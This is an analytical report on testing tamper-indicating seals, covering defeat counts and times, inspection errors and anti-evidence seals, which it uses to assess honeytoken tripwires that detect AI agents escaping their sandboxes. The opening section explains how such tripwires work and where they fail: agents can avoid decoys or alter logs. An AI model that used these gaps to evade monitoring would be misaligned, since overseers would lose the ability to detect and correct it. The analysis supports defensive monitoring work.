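# Defeat records of tamper-indicating seals and what they imply for tripwire-based AI monitoring

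## Seals, tags and tripwires: what they record and what counts as a defeat

A tamper-indicating seal leaves lasting evidence when someone opens the thing it closes, but it does not keep anyone out. Examples include the plastic film around the cap of a medicine bottle and the numbered metal strap on the door of a railway wagon. People have used seals for at least 7,000 years and now put them on cargo, utility meters, ballots, forensic evidence and containers of nuclear material. Johnston (2006), in *Tamper-Indicating Seals*, estimated that people in the United States install or inspect well over 10 million seals a day, or more than 200 million counting tamper-evident packaging. Johnston, a physicist, at the time headed a team at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, that tested seals by trying to get past them.

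Companies that run AI agents, which are programs built on language models that carry out computer tasks with little supervision, have begun to set tripwires. These are signals that should fire only when an agent does something outside its task. Like a seal, a tripwire can be useful without blocking the way, because someone can learn from it that the agent went where it should not have. Testers have studied seals for decades and tripwires for AI agents only briefly, so research on seals offers evidence that is not yet available for tripwires.

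### Locks, alarms and seals

A lock delays entry. A padlock on a garden shed slows a thief but seldom stops a determined one. An intrusion alarm reports entry as it happens, so a shop's burglar alarm can bring the police while the burglar is still inside. But alarms are expensive, tend to go off when nothing is wrong, and only work if police or guards are ready to respond. A seal records entry for someone to discover later, and achieves nothing if nobody checks it. A buyer who finds the film on a medicine bottle torn learns that someone has opened it, perhaps weeks earlier.

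For many purposes, it is enough to learn about tampering after it has happened. A shipping container may travel for years before it returns to its owner, and no guard force can follow it. Seals are light and cheap, many need no power, there is no key to keep track of, and a crew can remove one quickly in an emergency. Inventors patented disposable seals for railway wagons in the 1880s and 1890s. These seals mainly saved labour, because the railway could skip the cargo inventory if the seal was intact on arrival.

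Johnston objects to calling seals "tamper-proof". Many seals break easily, but they need to be hard to repair. A seal that nobody could disturb would hold no evidence of an attempt. Some products, however, are both lock and seal, such as the barrier seals on truck and container doors.

### The main families

Johnston puts the number of modern seal types at more than 5,000. Most belong to a handful of families.

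| Family | How it shows entry | Typical use |
|---|---|---|
| Adhesive label, tape or film | The material tears or distorts when someone peels it | Packages, documents, storage containers |
| Strap, wire loop or cable loop | The easiest way to open the loop is to cut it | Railway wagons, utility meters, nuclear containers |
| Bolt and other barrier seals | The steel resists hundreds to thousands of pounds of force, and forcing it leaves visible damage | Truck and shipping-container doors |
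| Fibre-optic loop | In the passive kind, cutting or replacing the fibres changes a photograph of the bundle's end | Nuclear safeguards |
| Electronic | A battery-powered circuit watches for a change, such as a light pulse that fails to return through a fibre | Nuclear safeguards, high-value cargo |

Nuclear safeguards are the measures inspectors use to verify that nobody diverts nuclear material from its declared uses. Safeguards regulators prefer the term "tamper-indicating device". The US Atomic Energy Commission's guide *Selection and use of pressure-sensitive seals on containers for on-site storage* (1973) covers adhesive seals on containers of special nuclear material, chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium. It classes these seals as passive devices that show on inspection whether entry has occurred, and allows them to double as labels. The present US regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory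 Commission (NRC), lists adhesive seals as one of several commercial types of tamper-indicating device.

### Why a seal needs an identity

A broken seal is evidence only if the intruder cannot replace it with an identical one. Johnston illustrates this with a guess that prehistoric people leaving a dwelling or a food store probably swept the ground in front of it and looked for footprints when they came back. A trespasser could hide the footprints by sweeping again, because the swept ground would look the same. By Neolithic times people were pressing carved designs into the clay stoppers of jars. Opening a jar destroyed the pattern, which was hard to make again without the original carving.

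A modern seal is usually identified by a serial number rather than a carving. The person who fits the seal records the number, and the inspector later checks it against the record. An undamaged seal with the wrong number is as much a sign of tampering as a cut one.

The serial number makes the seal a kind of tag. A tag is a device or feature that identifies an object. Johnston and Garcia give a car's licence plate as an example in *Analyzing Vulnerability Results for Tags and Tamper-Indicating Seals*. A security tag must be hard to copy and hard to "lift", which means moving it undamaged from one object to another without detection. A good tag must therefore reveal tampering, and a good seal must carry an identity. Shops use the word more loosely, for a label or device on merchandise that reveals or discourages theft.

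### What counts as a defeat

Defeating a seal means getting past it and leaving it, or a substitute, in a state that passes the inspection actually used. Tearing a seal off a container is not a defeat, because the inspector will find it broken or missing and know that someone has been inside. The seal has then worked, even if the cargo is gone. Seals are therefore a better defence against people who need their entry to stay secret than against people who only need time to get away. A thief who expects to be far away by the time of the inspection may not care that the break-in is discovered. A smuggler who hides drugs in somebody else's container and collects them at the other end needs everyone in between to believe that the doors stayed shut.

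Because the definition refers to an inspection, the same tampering can be a defeat at one site and a failure at another. Johnston and Garcia grade defeats by the inspection that the tampered seal survives. From lowest to highest, the grades are the usual procedure, an unusually careful look at the outside, an examination of the opened seal inside and out, and forensic analysis with the best available techniques. Even within a grade, detection is uncertain, because inspectors sometimes catch subtle work and sometimes overlook crude work. Johnston and Garcia see this as the main difference from locks and safes, since an attacker who defeats a seal has mostly fooled a person rather than beaten hardware.

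In a vulnerability assessment, testers look for ways to defeat a device, demonstrate those they find and often suggest remedies. The assessment has no natural end because testers cannot know whether they have found the best attack. Johnston and Garcia hold that every security device has several vulnerabilities and that an assessment that finds none is worthless. Their view is consistent with the record of the Los Alamos team, which defeated every seal it studied.

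How well a seal performs depends heavily on its use protocol, which is everything people do with the seal, including buying, shipping, storing, fitting and inspecting it, keeping records, disposing of the remains and training staff. Johnston and Garcia judge that a seal is no better than its use protocol, and Johnston adds that a modest seal used carefully can outperform a sophisticated one used carelessly. Many inspectors, for example, have no genuine seal to compare with the one they are checking. The 2010 guide discussed in NRC's *Regulatory Guide Periodic Review* covers the distribution and use of seals as well as the seals themselves. Any defeat in a test therefore happens under a particular protocol, and the result may not carry over to a site with a stricter or laxer one.

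An inspector can miss tampering or raise a false alarm by reporting tampering where there was none. Statisticians call a miss a Type 2 error and a false alarm a Type 1 error, and some of the seal literature uses the terms "false accept" and "false reject". Reducing one kind of error usually increases the other. For example, an inspector who treats every scratch as suspicious will miss little tampering but raise many false alarms. Johnston and Garcia regard the two errors as about equally unwelcome in most applications, because an accusation of tampering can have serious repercussions. The exceptions they make are for goods cheap enough to throw away on suspicion and for cases where a reliable forensic check can follow. The proportion of alarms that are false depends on how rare tampering is as well as on how strict the inspector is.

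### Four links: sensing, keeping, reading, responding

Seals, tags and tripwires depend on four steps: the device senses the entry, the evidence lasts until someone inspects it, the inspector reads it correctly, and someone responds. If any step fails, the owner is no better off than with no device at all. On a sealed railway wagon, the strap breaks when a thief opens the door and stays broken for the rest of the journey. At the destination, a clerk sees the damage or compares the seal's number with the paperwork, and the railway counts the cargo and starts an investigation.

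According to Johnston, the main weakness of existing seals is how they store evidence. Most detect entry reasonably well, but they must then protect the evidence while the owner isn't watching and the intruder has access to it. The intruder may hide or erase it before the inspector arrives.

Johnston proposes the anti-evidence seal as a remedy. The seal starts out storing a secret that means "no entry so far" and erases it as soon as it senses an opening. The inspector asks for the secret, and its absence signals tampering. An intruder has no mark to remove and would have to guess the erased secret. A two-byte secret has 2¹⁶ possible values, so a guess succeeds one time in 65,536. With four bytes, the odds fall to about one in 4.3 billion.

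One prototype, the Time Trap, sits inside the container and generates a random number as its key. When the container opens, the device calculates a code from the key and the current time, displays the code and the time, and erases the key. Johnston gives a simplified example with a key of 97,216 and a time of 10:30. Dividing 97,216 by 1,030 and dropping the fraction gives 94. Dividing 94 by 26 leaves a remainder of 16, the position of P in the alphabet. An owner who opens the container at 10:30 and sees a P can conclude that the key was still there, unless the letter matched by chance. If someone had opened the container earlier, the key would be gone and the device could no longer calculate the right letter.

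The design also helps ensure that inspectors check the seal, since they have to report the secret to headquarters and can hardly do so without looking. Johnston describes inspectors who only claim to have looked as a real problem in many programmes. Electronic readers create a different problem, because inspectors tend to believe a reader that shows a seal is good even when the seal has obvious physical damage.

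A burglar alarm has the same four links, but it sends its signal immediately, so it has little to store and depends more on the response. Johnston and Garcia describe police who come slowly, or stop coming, after several nights of false alarms at the same bank, even though the sensor still works and the signal still arrives.

### Tripwires and honeytokens

For AI agents the commonest form of tripwire is the honeytoken, a decoy item such as a fake password that has no legitimate use, so that any use of it raises an alert. (In AI policy "tripwire" also has another meaning: Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, applies it to a level of capability that triggers a commitment to put safeguards in place, which is a threshold for policy and not a monitoring signal.)

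The honeytoken comes from network security, where defenders already used honeypots, decoy systems that reveal how an intruder behaves. In *Protocol Anomaly Detection IDS*, a message to a security mailing list, Paes de Barros (2003) asked why the decoy had to be a computer or a network when an account or a document would do, and introduced the word "honeytokens" for the idea. Later that year the security company Symantec (2003) published a fuller account, which gives the example of a hospital with hundreds of authorised users and perhaps millions of records. The hospital struggles to tell a nosy look-up from a proper one, so it adds a record for an invented patient named John F. Kennedy. No doctor or nurse has any reason to open that record, and anyone who does has probably been browsing.

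Tripwires are attractive because their alerts need so little interpretation. FDD (2021), a Washington think tank, contrasts two alerts on a defender's screen. One reports unusual activity by Smith, a real employee, and the defender must decide whether it deserves attention and then whether it means a breach. The other reports activity by Jones, who does not exist. The US cybersecurity agency CISA reasons the same way in guidance quoted by Starks (2026) in *CISA promotes a fresh way to deter cyberattackers*, which says that any interaction with a honeytoken "strongly suggests malicious or otherwise unauthorized activity". Such an alert is still not proof. Symantec acknowledges that the person who opened a decoy file may be a confused employee, and recommends other checks to establish intent.

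Anthropic's *Containing AI agents with honeytokens* (2026) applies the method to agents that exceed their scope or escape their sandbox, the restricted environment they are supposed to work in. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic tests digital tripwires for AI agents escaping their sandboxes*, describes two ways to use the decoy. Defenders can monitor the service that a fake credential appears to open and receive an alert when anyone tries the credential. Alternatively, a filter can inspect the agent's requests to its underlying language model and block any that contain the decoy text.

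Both versions fit the chain. The watched service or the filter does the sensing. The evidence goes into an alert or a log, where it is safer than on a cargo door as long as the agent cannot alter the log. A person still has to read an alert and decide what to do, and the agent may carry on in the meantime. The filter reads the evidence and responds by itself within a single request. In that respect it is closer to an alarm with a guard than to a seal, and a false alarm immediately interrupts legitimate work.

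A decoy also detects less than a seal does. Anyone entering through a door disturbs a properly fitted seal, but an agent can cross a boundary without encountering the honeytoken placed beyond it. An intact seal with the right number means that either nobody entered by that door or somebody defeated the seal. An untouched honeytoken doesn't show whether the agent kept to its task or strayed somewhere else.

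## Laboratory tests in which trained assessors defeated seals

Between 1996 and 2006, the Vulnerability Assessment Team at Los Alamos, which Johnston had led since 1992, published defeat counts and times for a growing collection of seals. The team defeated every seal it studied in detail, usually within minutes and with cheap tools. The strength of this evidence depends on what the team timed, which seals it tested, and how it decided that an attack had worked.

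### From 94 seals to 244

*Physical Security and Tamper-Indicating Devices* (Johnston and Garcia, 1996) reported on 94 designs, most of them in widespread use. They were 28 adhesive tapes, 18 metal cables, 13 plastic seals, 10 metal ribbons, 10 bolt seals, 8 wire loops, three electronic seals, two passive fibre-optic seals and two secure containers. The team demonstrated one to three defeats for each design, 132 in all.

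Every attack was low-tech, which Johnston and Garcia define as needing only inexpensive tools and supplies that the public can buy, at most an ordinary machine shop, and whatever help manufacturers or users readily give to anyone. One person could carry everything. Some defeats took considerable practice and the manual skill of an average artist or artisan, but many did not. The equipment for a single defeat cost $56 on average, ranging from 15 cents to $750.

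Johnston, Garcia and Pacheco (2002), in *Efficacy of Tamper Indicating Devices*, raised the count to 198 seals and 289 defeats. The official abstract calls these 198 seals "additional", but the total must be cumulative, because adding them to the earlier 94 would give 292, and a year later Johnston, Garcia and colleagues (2003) counted only 213 in *New Approaches to Tamper and Intrusion Detection for Safeguards and Transport Security*.

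In April 2006, *New Research on Tamper-Indicating Seals* (Johnston 2006) reported the last count, 393 defeats of 244 designs. The team had also examined about 200 more designs in less detail, with similar results. Over half of the 244 had critical uses, and 46 of them were used in nuclear safeguards.

| Year | Seals | Defeats | Mean time | Median time | Defeats included in the times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
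| 1996 | 94 | 132 | 4.3 minutes | – | All 132 |
| 2002 | 198 | 289 | – | – | – |
| 2003 | 213 | – | 2.7 minutes | 1.0 minute | Not specified |
| 2006 | 244 | 393 | 1.4 minutes | 43 seconds | The fastest on each seal |

Johnston described the 2006 results in two articles, one in a utility-industry newsletter in April and one in *American Scientist* in November, and their figures differ slightly. The April article reports up to eight defeats per seal, a median cost of nine cents to repeat an attack, and a feasible but harder remedy for 27% of attacks. The November article gives up to six defeats, five cents and 30%. This section uses the April figures because the team repeated the nine-cent figure in later talks and only the April article explains how the team confirmed its defeats.

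### What the times measure

The mean defeat times for 1996 (4.3 minutes) and 2006 (1.4 minutes) are not comparable. The 1996 figure averages all 132 defeats, including slower second and third ways past the same seal, while the 2006 figure averages only the fastest defeat of each seal. If the team had three ways past one seal, taking 1, 5 and 12 minutes, the 1996 method would count all three, which average 6 minutes, and the 2006 method would count only the 1-minute defeat.

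The collection had also grown by 150 designs, and the team may have found quicker attacks on the old ones. Defeat times in 1996 ranged from 3 seconds to 125 minutes, and without the longest one the 1996 mean would drop to about 3.4 minutes. So the fall from 4.3 to 1.4 minutes is no evidence that seals became weaker or that the testers became faster.

The 2006 median describes a typical seal better than the mean does. Assessors defeated half the designs in 43 seconds or less, but a minority took much longer, which raised the mean to about twice the median. According to Johnston, each of the 244 designs took about 30 minutes or less to defeat.

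These times leave out most of the work. In *Vulnerability Assessments of Tamper-Indicating Seals*, a talk to a US–Russian working group, Johnston (2006) defined attack time as the time spent at the container, which excludes devising the attack, preparing for it elsewhere and practising. Devising the fastest attack on each seal took the team a mean of 2.3 hours and a median of 12 minutes. Becoming proficient often took much longer, but Johnston gave no figure for that.

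Johnston calls the time needed to devise an attack perhaps the most telling statistic, because it suggests that the attacks are fairly obvious. But the team members had studied seals for up to 15 years, and a newcomer would probably need longer. The figure also covers only ideas that worked. The gap between the mean and the median shows that a few seals took the team many hours.

Whether 43 seconds is short depends on how long an attacker has with the seal. At a truck stop where the driver is away for five minutes, a seal that takes half an hour to defeat offers real protection. In a warehouse left unattended over a weekend, an attacker has enough time even for the two-hour defeat of 1996, so protection depends only on how well the seal is inspected later.

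### Price and electronics

Expensive seals took hardly any longer to defeat than cheap ones. Over the 393 attacks, the correlation between a seal's price and the time to defeat it was r = 0.10, which means that a linear relationship with price explains only about 1% of the variation in defeat time. On average, each extra dollar in the unit price added 0.3 seconds, so a seal costing $100 more would delay an intruder about half a minute longer.

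The correlation with the seal's level of technology was slightly higher, at r = 0.19, which explains under 4% of the variation. Earlier counts gave similar results. In 1996 the correlation with price was 0.08, and an extra dollar added about a second to the defeat time. In 2003 an extra dollar added 1.6 seconds. The slope evidently varies from count to count, but it was tiny each time.

Johnston and Garcia also compared the price of a seal with the cost of defeating it. The correlation was stronger, at 0.31, but each extra dollar in the seal's price added only about 50 cents to the cost of a first attack. A second attack on the same type of seal cost much less because the intruder could reuse most of the tools. By 2006 the median cost of tools and supplies was $5, and repeating the attack cost nine cents.

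These results matter most to buyers of electronic seals. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Anti-Evidence Seals* (2006) lists prices of $25 to $2,000 for conventional electronic seals and 4 cents to $20 for mechanical ones. Johnston concluded that electronic seals were not substantially better, at least as manufacturers then designed them and customers used them. This is partly because electronic seals have more components to attack and partly because inspectors trust the devices that read them. Johnston and colleagues add that many high-tech additions, such as bar codes and radio transponders, help track inventory but don't help detect tampering.

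The headline correlation rests on little evidence about electronic seals. Only three of the 94 designs in 1996 were electronic, and Johnston gives no separate number for 2006. The correlation also covers only the time needed to defeat a seal, and two seals that each take a minute to defeat might differ greatly in how easy the tampering is to notice afterwards. The Los Alamos reports do not give a detection rate for each seal, so they cannot show whether tampering is easier to notice on expensive seals.

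### How careful an inspection a defeat survives

The team's four-level scale, the Los Alamos Defeat Categorization Scheme, partly fills this gap. It numbers the grades described earlier from type 1, a defeat that passes the usual inspection, to type 4, which even forensic analysis would not reveal. A type 2 defeat passes a careful look at the outside of the seal. An attack that leaves a visible mark only on the inside, for instance, can rank no higher than type 2, because an inspector who opens the seal will find the mark.

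Johnston and Garcia rated about 15% of the 289 defeats in the 2002 collection (roughly 43) as type 4, the grade for attacks that no technology could detect. They concede that this grade is problematic, since nobody can prove that an attack is undetectable. They assigned it when they could think of no method that would detect the attack. Someone with better forensic knowledge might therefore move some of these defeats down the scale.

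Every seal was defeated, but the team judged that about 85% of the defeats left evidence that a more thorough inspection could have found. However, a clerk who checks hundreds of containers a day cannot cut open every seal, and a forensic laboratory can examine only a small sample.

### How the team knew that an attack had worked

For the 2006 count, the team declared a seal defeated when an attack reliably fooled the field inspection procedure used for the seal's application. If the team had no particular application to test, it followed the manufacturer's recommended procedure. If the manufacturer had none, the team devised one it considered typical for that type of seal.

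The standard of proof varied a great deal, as Johnston makes clear in a breakdown of the 393 attacks.

| Basis for calling the attack a defeat | Share | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Rigorous blind or double-blind tests with actual users or inspectors | 7% | 28 |
| Informal tests in which users or inspectors examined attacked seals | 7% | 28 |
| A demonstration, after which users or inspectors called the attack viable | 22% | 86 |
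| A briefing that convinced the users | 30% | 118 |
| The team's own judgement, with no user or application to test against | 34% | 134 |

In a blind test, the inspectors do not know which seals the testers have attacked. In a double-blind test, the people running the session do not know either, so they cannot reveal it. Only about 14% of the defeats, counting the informal tests, are based on an inspector examining an attacked seal and missing the attack, while the rest are based on someone's opinion that an inspector would miss it.

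Those opinions are some evidence, because the users had chosen these seals and had little reason to agree that they were easy to defeat. They also knew their inspection procedures better than the testers did. But agreeing after a demonstration that an attack could work is different from missing the tampering during a routine inspection, and it doesn't show whether the attack would go undetected nine times in ten or one time in three.

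The 34% judged by the team alone are the weakest part of the record, because the team was judging its own work. Some of these seals were not yet in field use, so there were no inspectors to test. The team did have ample opportunity to develop good judgement, since it had seen many attacks succeed against real inspectors.

The blind tests probably favoured the inspectors. Johnston and Garcia report that security managers often send their best inspectors to such tests and that these inspectors are unavoidably on high alert. An attack that gets past them should get past an average inspector on an ordinary shift. However, inspectors often depart from their routine procedure during a test, so the results do not transfer exactly to routine inspections. In a separate trial with packaged goods, 72 tamper-detection experts did no better than chance, which suggests that expertise alone is weak protection.

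Few of the defeats were rigorously tested because, according to Johnston and Garcia, sponsors were rarely willing to pay for such tests. They were usually content to hear about the attacks, watch a demonstration or examine attacked seals. The 393 defeats include only successful attacks, and Johnston does not report how many others the team tried and abandoned, so the series cannot be used to estimate how often an attempted attack works.

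### Practised testers, free samples and the choice of seals

All the defeat times are for one well-practised person working alone. An opportunist seeing a seal for the first time would be slower and make more mistakes. But a determined intruder could practise as the testers did, because most seal manufacturers give away samples. Johnston and Garcia think it is usually unreasonable to assume that an adversary cannot obtain large numbers of seals.

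The testers sometimes faced tighter constraints than a real intruder would. Sponsors often gave them a single seal and required its return undamaged, though an effective assessment can take dozens or hundreds. Assessors also work to a budget and a deadline that an intruder may not have. These constraints may have made the published defeat times longer than a real intruder would need.

The laboratory was also easier because the assessors did not have to get past other security to reach the seal. Organisations seldom use a seal by itself. It may be inside a building with fences, guards and intrusion detectors, whereas the published times start with the attacker already at the container. Johnston and Garcia describe the interactions between such layers as extraordinarily difficult to analyse, and the team's figures for individual seals do not include them.

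The way the seals were chosen limits what the results show about other designs. The 244 designs are about 5% of the more than 5,000 that Johnston estimates exist. The reports do not describe a random sample, and sponsors often asked the team to examine a particular seal. Some sponsors may have brought seals they already distrusted, and others the ones they relied on most. If the sample had been random, a standard calculation would show with 95% confidence that at most about 1.2% of all designs could withstand this team.

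Even so, the result probably extends well beyond the 244 seals. Los Alamos National Laboratory notes that many of the 5,000 designs are virtually indistinguishable and that most derive from the same dozen or so concepts. The team's collection covered the main families. A new wire loop with a different crimp would probably be defeated too, though a seal that works on a new principle might not be.

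The tests had no set end point, so faster attacks than those recorded may exist. Testers could also keep going until something worked, which makes defeating every seal less impressive than it would be under a fixed time limit. The short devising times largely answer this second concern, since for half of the seals the team took 12 minutes or less to think of its fastest attack.

### Replication and assessments after 2006

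No independent team appears to have published a repeat of the series. Los Alamos National Laboratory stated in 2006 that people at other institutions had also shown existing seals to be easy to defeat, but it did not name the people or institutions, or say how many seals they tested or under what conditions.

The published results are hard for outsiders to check. When Los Alamos National Laboratory announced the work on the first 94 seals, it said that the researchers would not single out commercial products for criticism or freely release instructions for defeating them. Johnston and Garcia recommend publishing a summary without sensitive details, so that others can judge how thorough an assessment was without learning how to repeat the attacks. This precaution is sensible, but it limits the public record mainly to totals and averages, which nobody can use to compare two named products or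 recalculate the correlation.

By 2010 Johnston and a colleague, Jon Warner, were running a Vulnerability Assessment Team at Argonne National Laboratory, another US government laboratory. Their work there continued the Los Alamos programme and was not an independent check on it. *Better Approaches to Physical Tamper Detection* (Johnston and Warner, 2010) presented the same 244 seals, 393 attacks and averages as four years earlier.

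The claims later became broader. *The Argonne Vulnerability Assessment Team* (2012), a four-page brochure from Argonne National Laboratory, gives a total of well over 1,000 security and safeguards devices, systems and programmes, and states that the team had shown how to defeat all these technologies easily with widely available tools. The total includes locks, voting machines, satellite-navigation equipment and biometric readers as well as seals. The brochure doesn't count seals separately or give defeat times, so its total cannot extend the series of 94, 198 and 244.

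No later assessment of comparable size that reports defeat times and costs appears to be public, so the best available figures are about 20 years old. They cover seals sold between the early 1990s and 2006 and provide little evidence of how newer electronic designs would perform.

### Countermeasures

Security managers who saw the team's results sometimes asked whether there was any point in using seals. Johnston answered that seals can be quite effective if people use them correctly. About 60% of the 393 attacks had simple and inexpensive countermeasures, and another 27% had feasible but more complicated or costly ones. Johnston does not claim a practical remedy for the remaining 13%, or about 50 attacks.

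Some remedies are minor changes to the seal, but most change how people fit and inspect it. An inspector who knows the likely attacks on a seal can look for signs of them. Johnston, Warner and colleagues (2006), in *New Tamper-Indicating Seals*, say this takes substantial training, many samples of attacked seals and a lot of practice. In their experience, many users are unwilling or unable to spend the time and money.

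The 60% is a share of attacks, and the share of seals that cheap measures would make secure could be much smaller. If a seal has two known defeats and only one has a cheap remedy, half of the attacks on it have a simple countermeasure, but an intruder can still use the other. The team found an average of 1.6 defeats per seal and may have missed others.

The reports also don't show that each proposed remedy worked. Johnston lists rigorous testing of countermeasures as the final step of a full assessment, but gives no results from such tests. Johnston and Garcia warn that changing a seal or how it is used can introduce new vulnerabilities. Ideally, each change would be followed by a fresh assessment, but this rarely happens.

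Johnston and colleagues found in 2002 that users and manufacturers almost never made the simple changes that could have improved seals dramatically. Johnston and Garcia describe a familiar pattern in which a distressed manager asks whether there is a simple fix, relaxes on hearing that there is, and never implements it. Better inspection could probably catch many of these attacks, but the organisations the team dealt with seldom adopted it.

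### Anti-evidence seals

The team also responded by redesigning the seal. Los Alamos built several electronic prototypes of the anti-evidence seal, which erases a stored secret when someone opens it. The parts for each prototype cost between $5 and $20.

These seals differ in how the inspector obtains the secret. A password seal reveals it only to someone who enters the right password, and erases it after a wrong one. The Time Trap needs no password because an intruder has to open the container before its owner does, and the first opening erases the key. The code the intruder saw is little help in recovering the key, since about 400 different keys would have produced the same code at that moment.

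The prototypes gave answers shorter than a two-byte secret, which made the answers easier to read but also easier to guess. The working Time Trap displayed two letters, each from a set of 13, which makes 169 combinations and about a 0.6% chance of guessing correctly. The Talking Truck Cargo Seal used one of 135 spoken slogans, which makes the chance 0.7%. The cheapest prototype, the Blinking Lights Seal, had only 25 possible answers, so if 1,000 intruders each guessed at random, about 40 would be right. A longer secret would make guessing harder and need little extra memory, but it would be less convenient for the inspector.

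Erasing a secret protects only the evidence of an opening, so the sensor must still detect it and the owner must keep the secret from leaking before the inspection. Johnston and colleagues acknowledge that no electronic seal can reliably distinguish a failed battery from tampering. Their Time Trap therefore erases its key when the voltage falls too low, so a worn-out battery produces a false alarm.

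Passive fibre-optic seals, which Los Alamos National Laboratory classes as anti-evidence seals, were already in use. Their undisturbed pattern of fibres serves as visible evidence that nobody has opened the container, so their security depends on the pattern being too complex to copy. Los Alamos reports that such patterns were often easier to counterfeit than one might assume, and its team had defeated both of the passive fibre-optic seals in its 1996 collection. A secret that disappears should be harder to copy than a visible pattern, but this also needs testing.

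The developers claimed more for their new seals than their tests had shown. Los Alamos rated the security of its four main prototypes as "high" or "medium to high" and that of all conventional seals as "low". It had more than 20 new designs, but only these four had gone beyond proof of principle. The laboratory attributed this to a small budget and a lack of interest in Washington. Johnston and Garcia had themselves warned that a product's proponents typically find few vulnerabilities when they test it. That warning also applies to the team that exposed the weaknesses of existing seals when it rates its own replacements.

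Warner and Johnston (2010) stated in *Chirping Tag and Seal* that anti-evidence seals had undergone no independent, external vulnerability assessment. They also listed battery life, sensor choice, possible sensor bypass, reliability and the false-alarm rate as unresolved. No independent assessment appears to have been published since, so the case for these seals rests on a plausible principle and on prototypes that only their designers have examined.

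The most detailed trial data concern a related device that reports continuously, using a method the team calls Town Crier monitoring. A sensor unit in a truck sends a coded "all OK" signal every second, and headquarters treats a prolonged silence or a wrong code as an intrusion. During 193 hours of monitoring, one of 697,197 signals went missing and none was wrong. The system detected all 36 intrusions, but with so few, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 8%, at 95% confidence. Warner and Johnston do not say whether any of the intruders tried to avoid detection.

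## Tests of whether people notice tampering

Most of the Los Alamos defeats rested on someone's opinion that an inspector would miss the tampering. A few experiments have tested this by asking people to tell tampered items from untouched ones. Two used consumer packaging and one used copies of ancient clay seals.

### Food and medicine packages

The seals most people meet are tamper-evident packaging, such as the film, foil liners and break-off caps on food and medicines. The United States made such packaging compulsory for over-the-counter medicines after someone put cyanide into capsules of the painkiller Tylenol in 1982 and killed seven people in the Chicago area. Sneden (1983), in *Testing of Tamper-Resistant Packaging*, a master's thesis at Michigan State University, points out that the new federal rule required a breached or missing barrier to give the user visible evidence of tampering,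 but included no test of whether a package would do so. More than 20 years later, Johnston still called the Food and Drug Administration's testing and performance requirements vague.

Johnston argues that manufacturers often design this packaging more to show due diligence and limit jury awards than to reveal tampering. They also dislike reminding customers that tampering happens, so they may explain the feature in small print or call it a "freshness seal". As a result, buyers may not know what an untouched package should look like.

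Experts in tamper detection did not do well with such packages either. When Johnston's team briefly tested 72 of them at the 7th Security Seals Symposium in Santa Barbara, California, they did no better than random guessing at identifying which food and drug products someone had tampered with. An undergraduate had prepared the packages quickly with readily available materials. In a newspaper article about the team, *Don't touch, don't enter, don't spoil*, Snodgrass (2006) adds that the student had no special skills and used mostly her own ideas.

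People perform at chance when they report tampering equally often in tampered and untouched packages. An expert performing at chance who suspects half of all packages misses half the tampering, while one who suspects a tenth of them misses 90%. Johnston does not report how often the experts missed tampering or how often they suspected untouched packages, so they may have been too trusting or too suspicious.

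Johnston also omits the number of products and the share that the student had tampered with. The number of products matters more here than the number of experts. If every expert had judged the same ten packages, the test would have produced 720 judgements but covered only ten packages, all from one student. The result could then depend on a few unusually good repairs. Johnston does not say how many of the experts inspected packaging for a living, either.

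Sneden's thesis describes an earlier test in much more detail. A small panel opened and repaired one package of each of 11 types and left another of each type alone. Sneden then showed 200 people in two Michigan towns, none with technical training in packaging, one package of each type, either the repaired one or the untouched one. Participants could handle the packages but not open them. For each package, they were asked whether someone had tampered with it and chose one of five answers ranging from "no" to "yes".

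| Answer | Tampered packages (1,099 answers) | Untouched packages (1,081 answers) |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" or "most likely" | About 25% | 18% |
| "Don't know" | About 15% | 15% |
| "Not likely" or "no" | 60% | 67% |

For seven of the 11 types, the answers about the tampered and untouched versions did not differ significantly. For an eighth, more than 40% of the people who saw the untouched package suspected tampering, a higher share than among those who saw the tampered one. People showed some ability to recognise tampering on two other types, but over 60% still failed to identify it.

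The remaining type, a metal breakaway cap, was the only one for which most people who saw the tampered version recognised the tampering (55%). Excluding the caps, people suspected about 22% of the tampered packages and 18% of the untouched ones, which is close to chance.

People's confidence in a closure was a poor guide to how well they noticed tampering with it. The same people rated breakaway caps 3.5 out of 5 for tamper resistance and another kind of closure 3.9, although their answers about the second did not differ significantly between the tampered and untouched versions.

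Sneden's panel knew about packaging and chose methods that were easy to carry out and hard to detect, so the figures apply to careful tampering. The packages date from 1983, and none fully met the new rule because they lacked the required labelling or distinctive design. The test is therefore better evidence about how people judge a repaired package than about the packaging on sale today.

### Suspicion of untouched items

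Before the main test, Sneden ran a pilot in which nobody had tampered with any of the packages. The participants were 43 staff and students from the university's School of Packaging, who knew only that the 34 packages might or might not be intact. They reported tampering in 21.7% of their 1,367 answers, and in 74% of the answers about one package.

The packages that attracted the most suspicion had ordinary imperfections from production and shipping. Rough handling by earlier participants probably added to the damage. Some "yes" answers were not firm accusations. One student answered "yes" but commented that the package was probably untouched and just looked too suspicious to buy.

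Volunteers in the clay-seal experiment were also too suspicious. In *Were ancient seals secure?*, Johnston and Martinez (2001) tested how much security clay impressions could have offered against methods and materials available thousands of years ago. Volunteers looked at an original impression, then judged which of the others were counterfeit. In Johnston's later account, they were wrong nearly a third of the time on average. They called far too many impressions fake, even though the team had told them that only a small minority were.

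Johnston's account does not give the number of volunteers or impressions, the proportion of fakes, or separate rates for misses and false alarms. But because fakes were scarce, most errors were probably false alarms. Suppose 10 of 100 impressions were fake and a volunteer made 30 errors. At most 10 could be misses, so the volunteer must have mistaken at least 20 of the 90 genuine impressions (22%) for fakes. Someone who called every impression genuine would have made only 10 errors but caught no fakes.

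### How test conditions distort the results

Johnston and Garcia call this excess of suspicion "artificial paranoia" and say it is typical of experiments that compare misses with false alarms. People in a test expect to find tampering, and unlike inspectors at work, they face no consequences for a wrong accusation. Tests therefore probably produce more false alarms than routine inspections.

The same alertness, and the habit of sending the best inspectors, can make inspectors look more capable in a test than on an ordinary day. People may also take longer in tests. Sneden's pilot participants spent an average of 45 minutes on 34 packages, or about 80 seconds each, which is far more than most shoppers would spend. A test also ensures that somebody looks at every item, whereas some inspectors at work only claim to have looked.

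Other test conditions make tampering harder to detect. Sneden's participants could not open a package to look for repairs or compare it with others of the same kind, as a shopper can at the shelf. The clay-seal team did not tell its volunteers how to recognise a counterfeit. An inspector who handles the same seal every day might do better than these volunteers. A miss rate from a test could therefore be too low or too high for routine work, and there is no standard correction.

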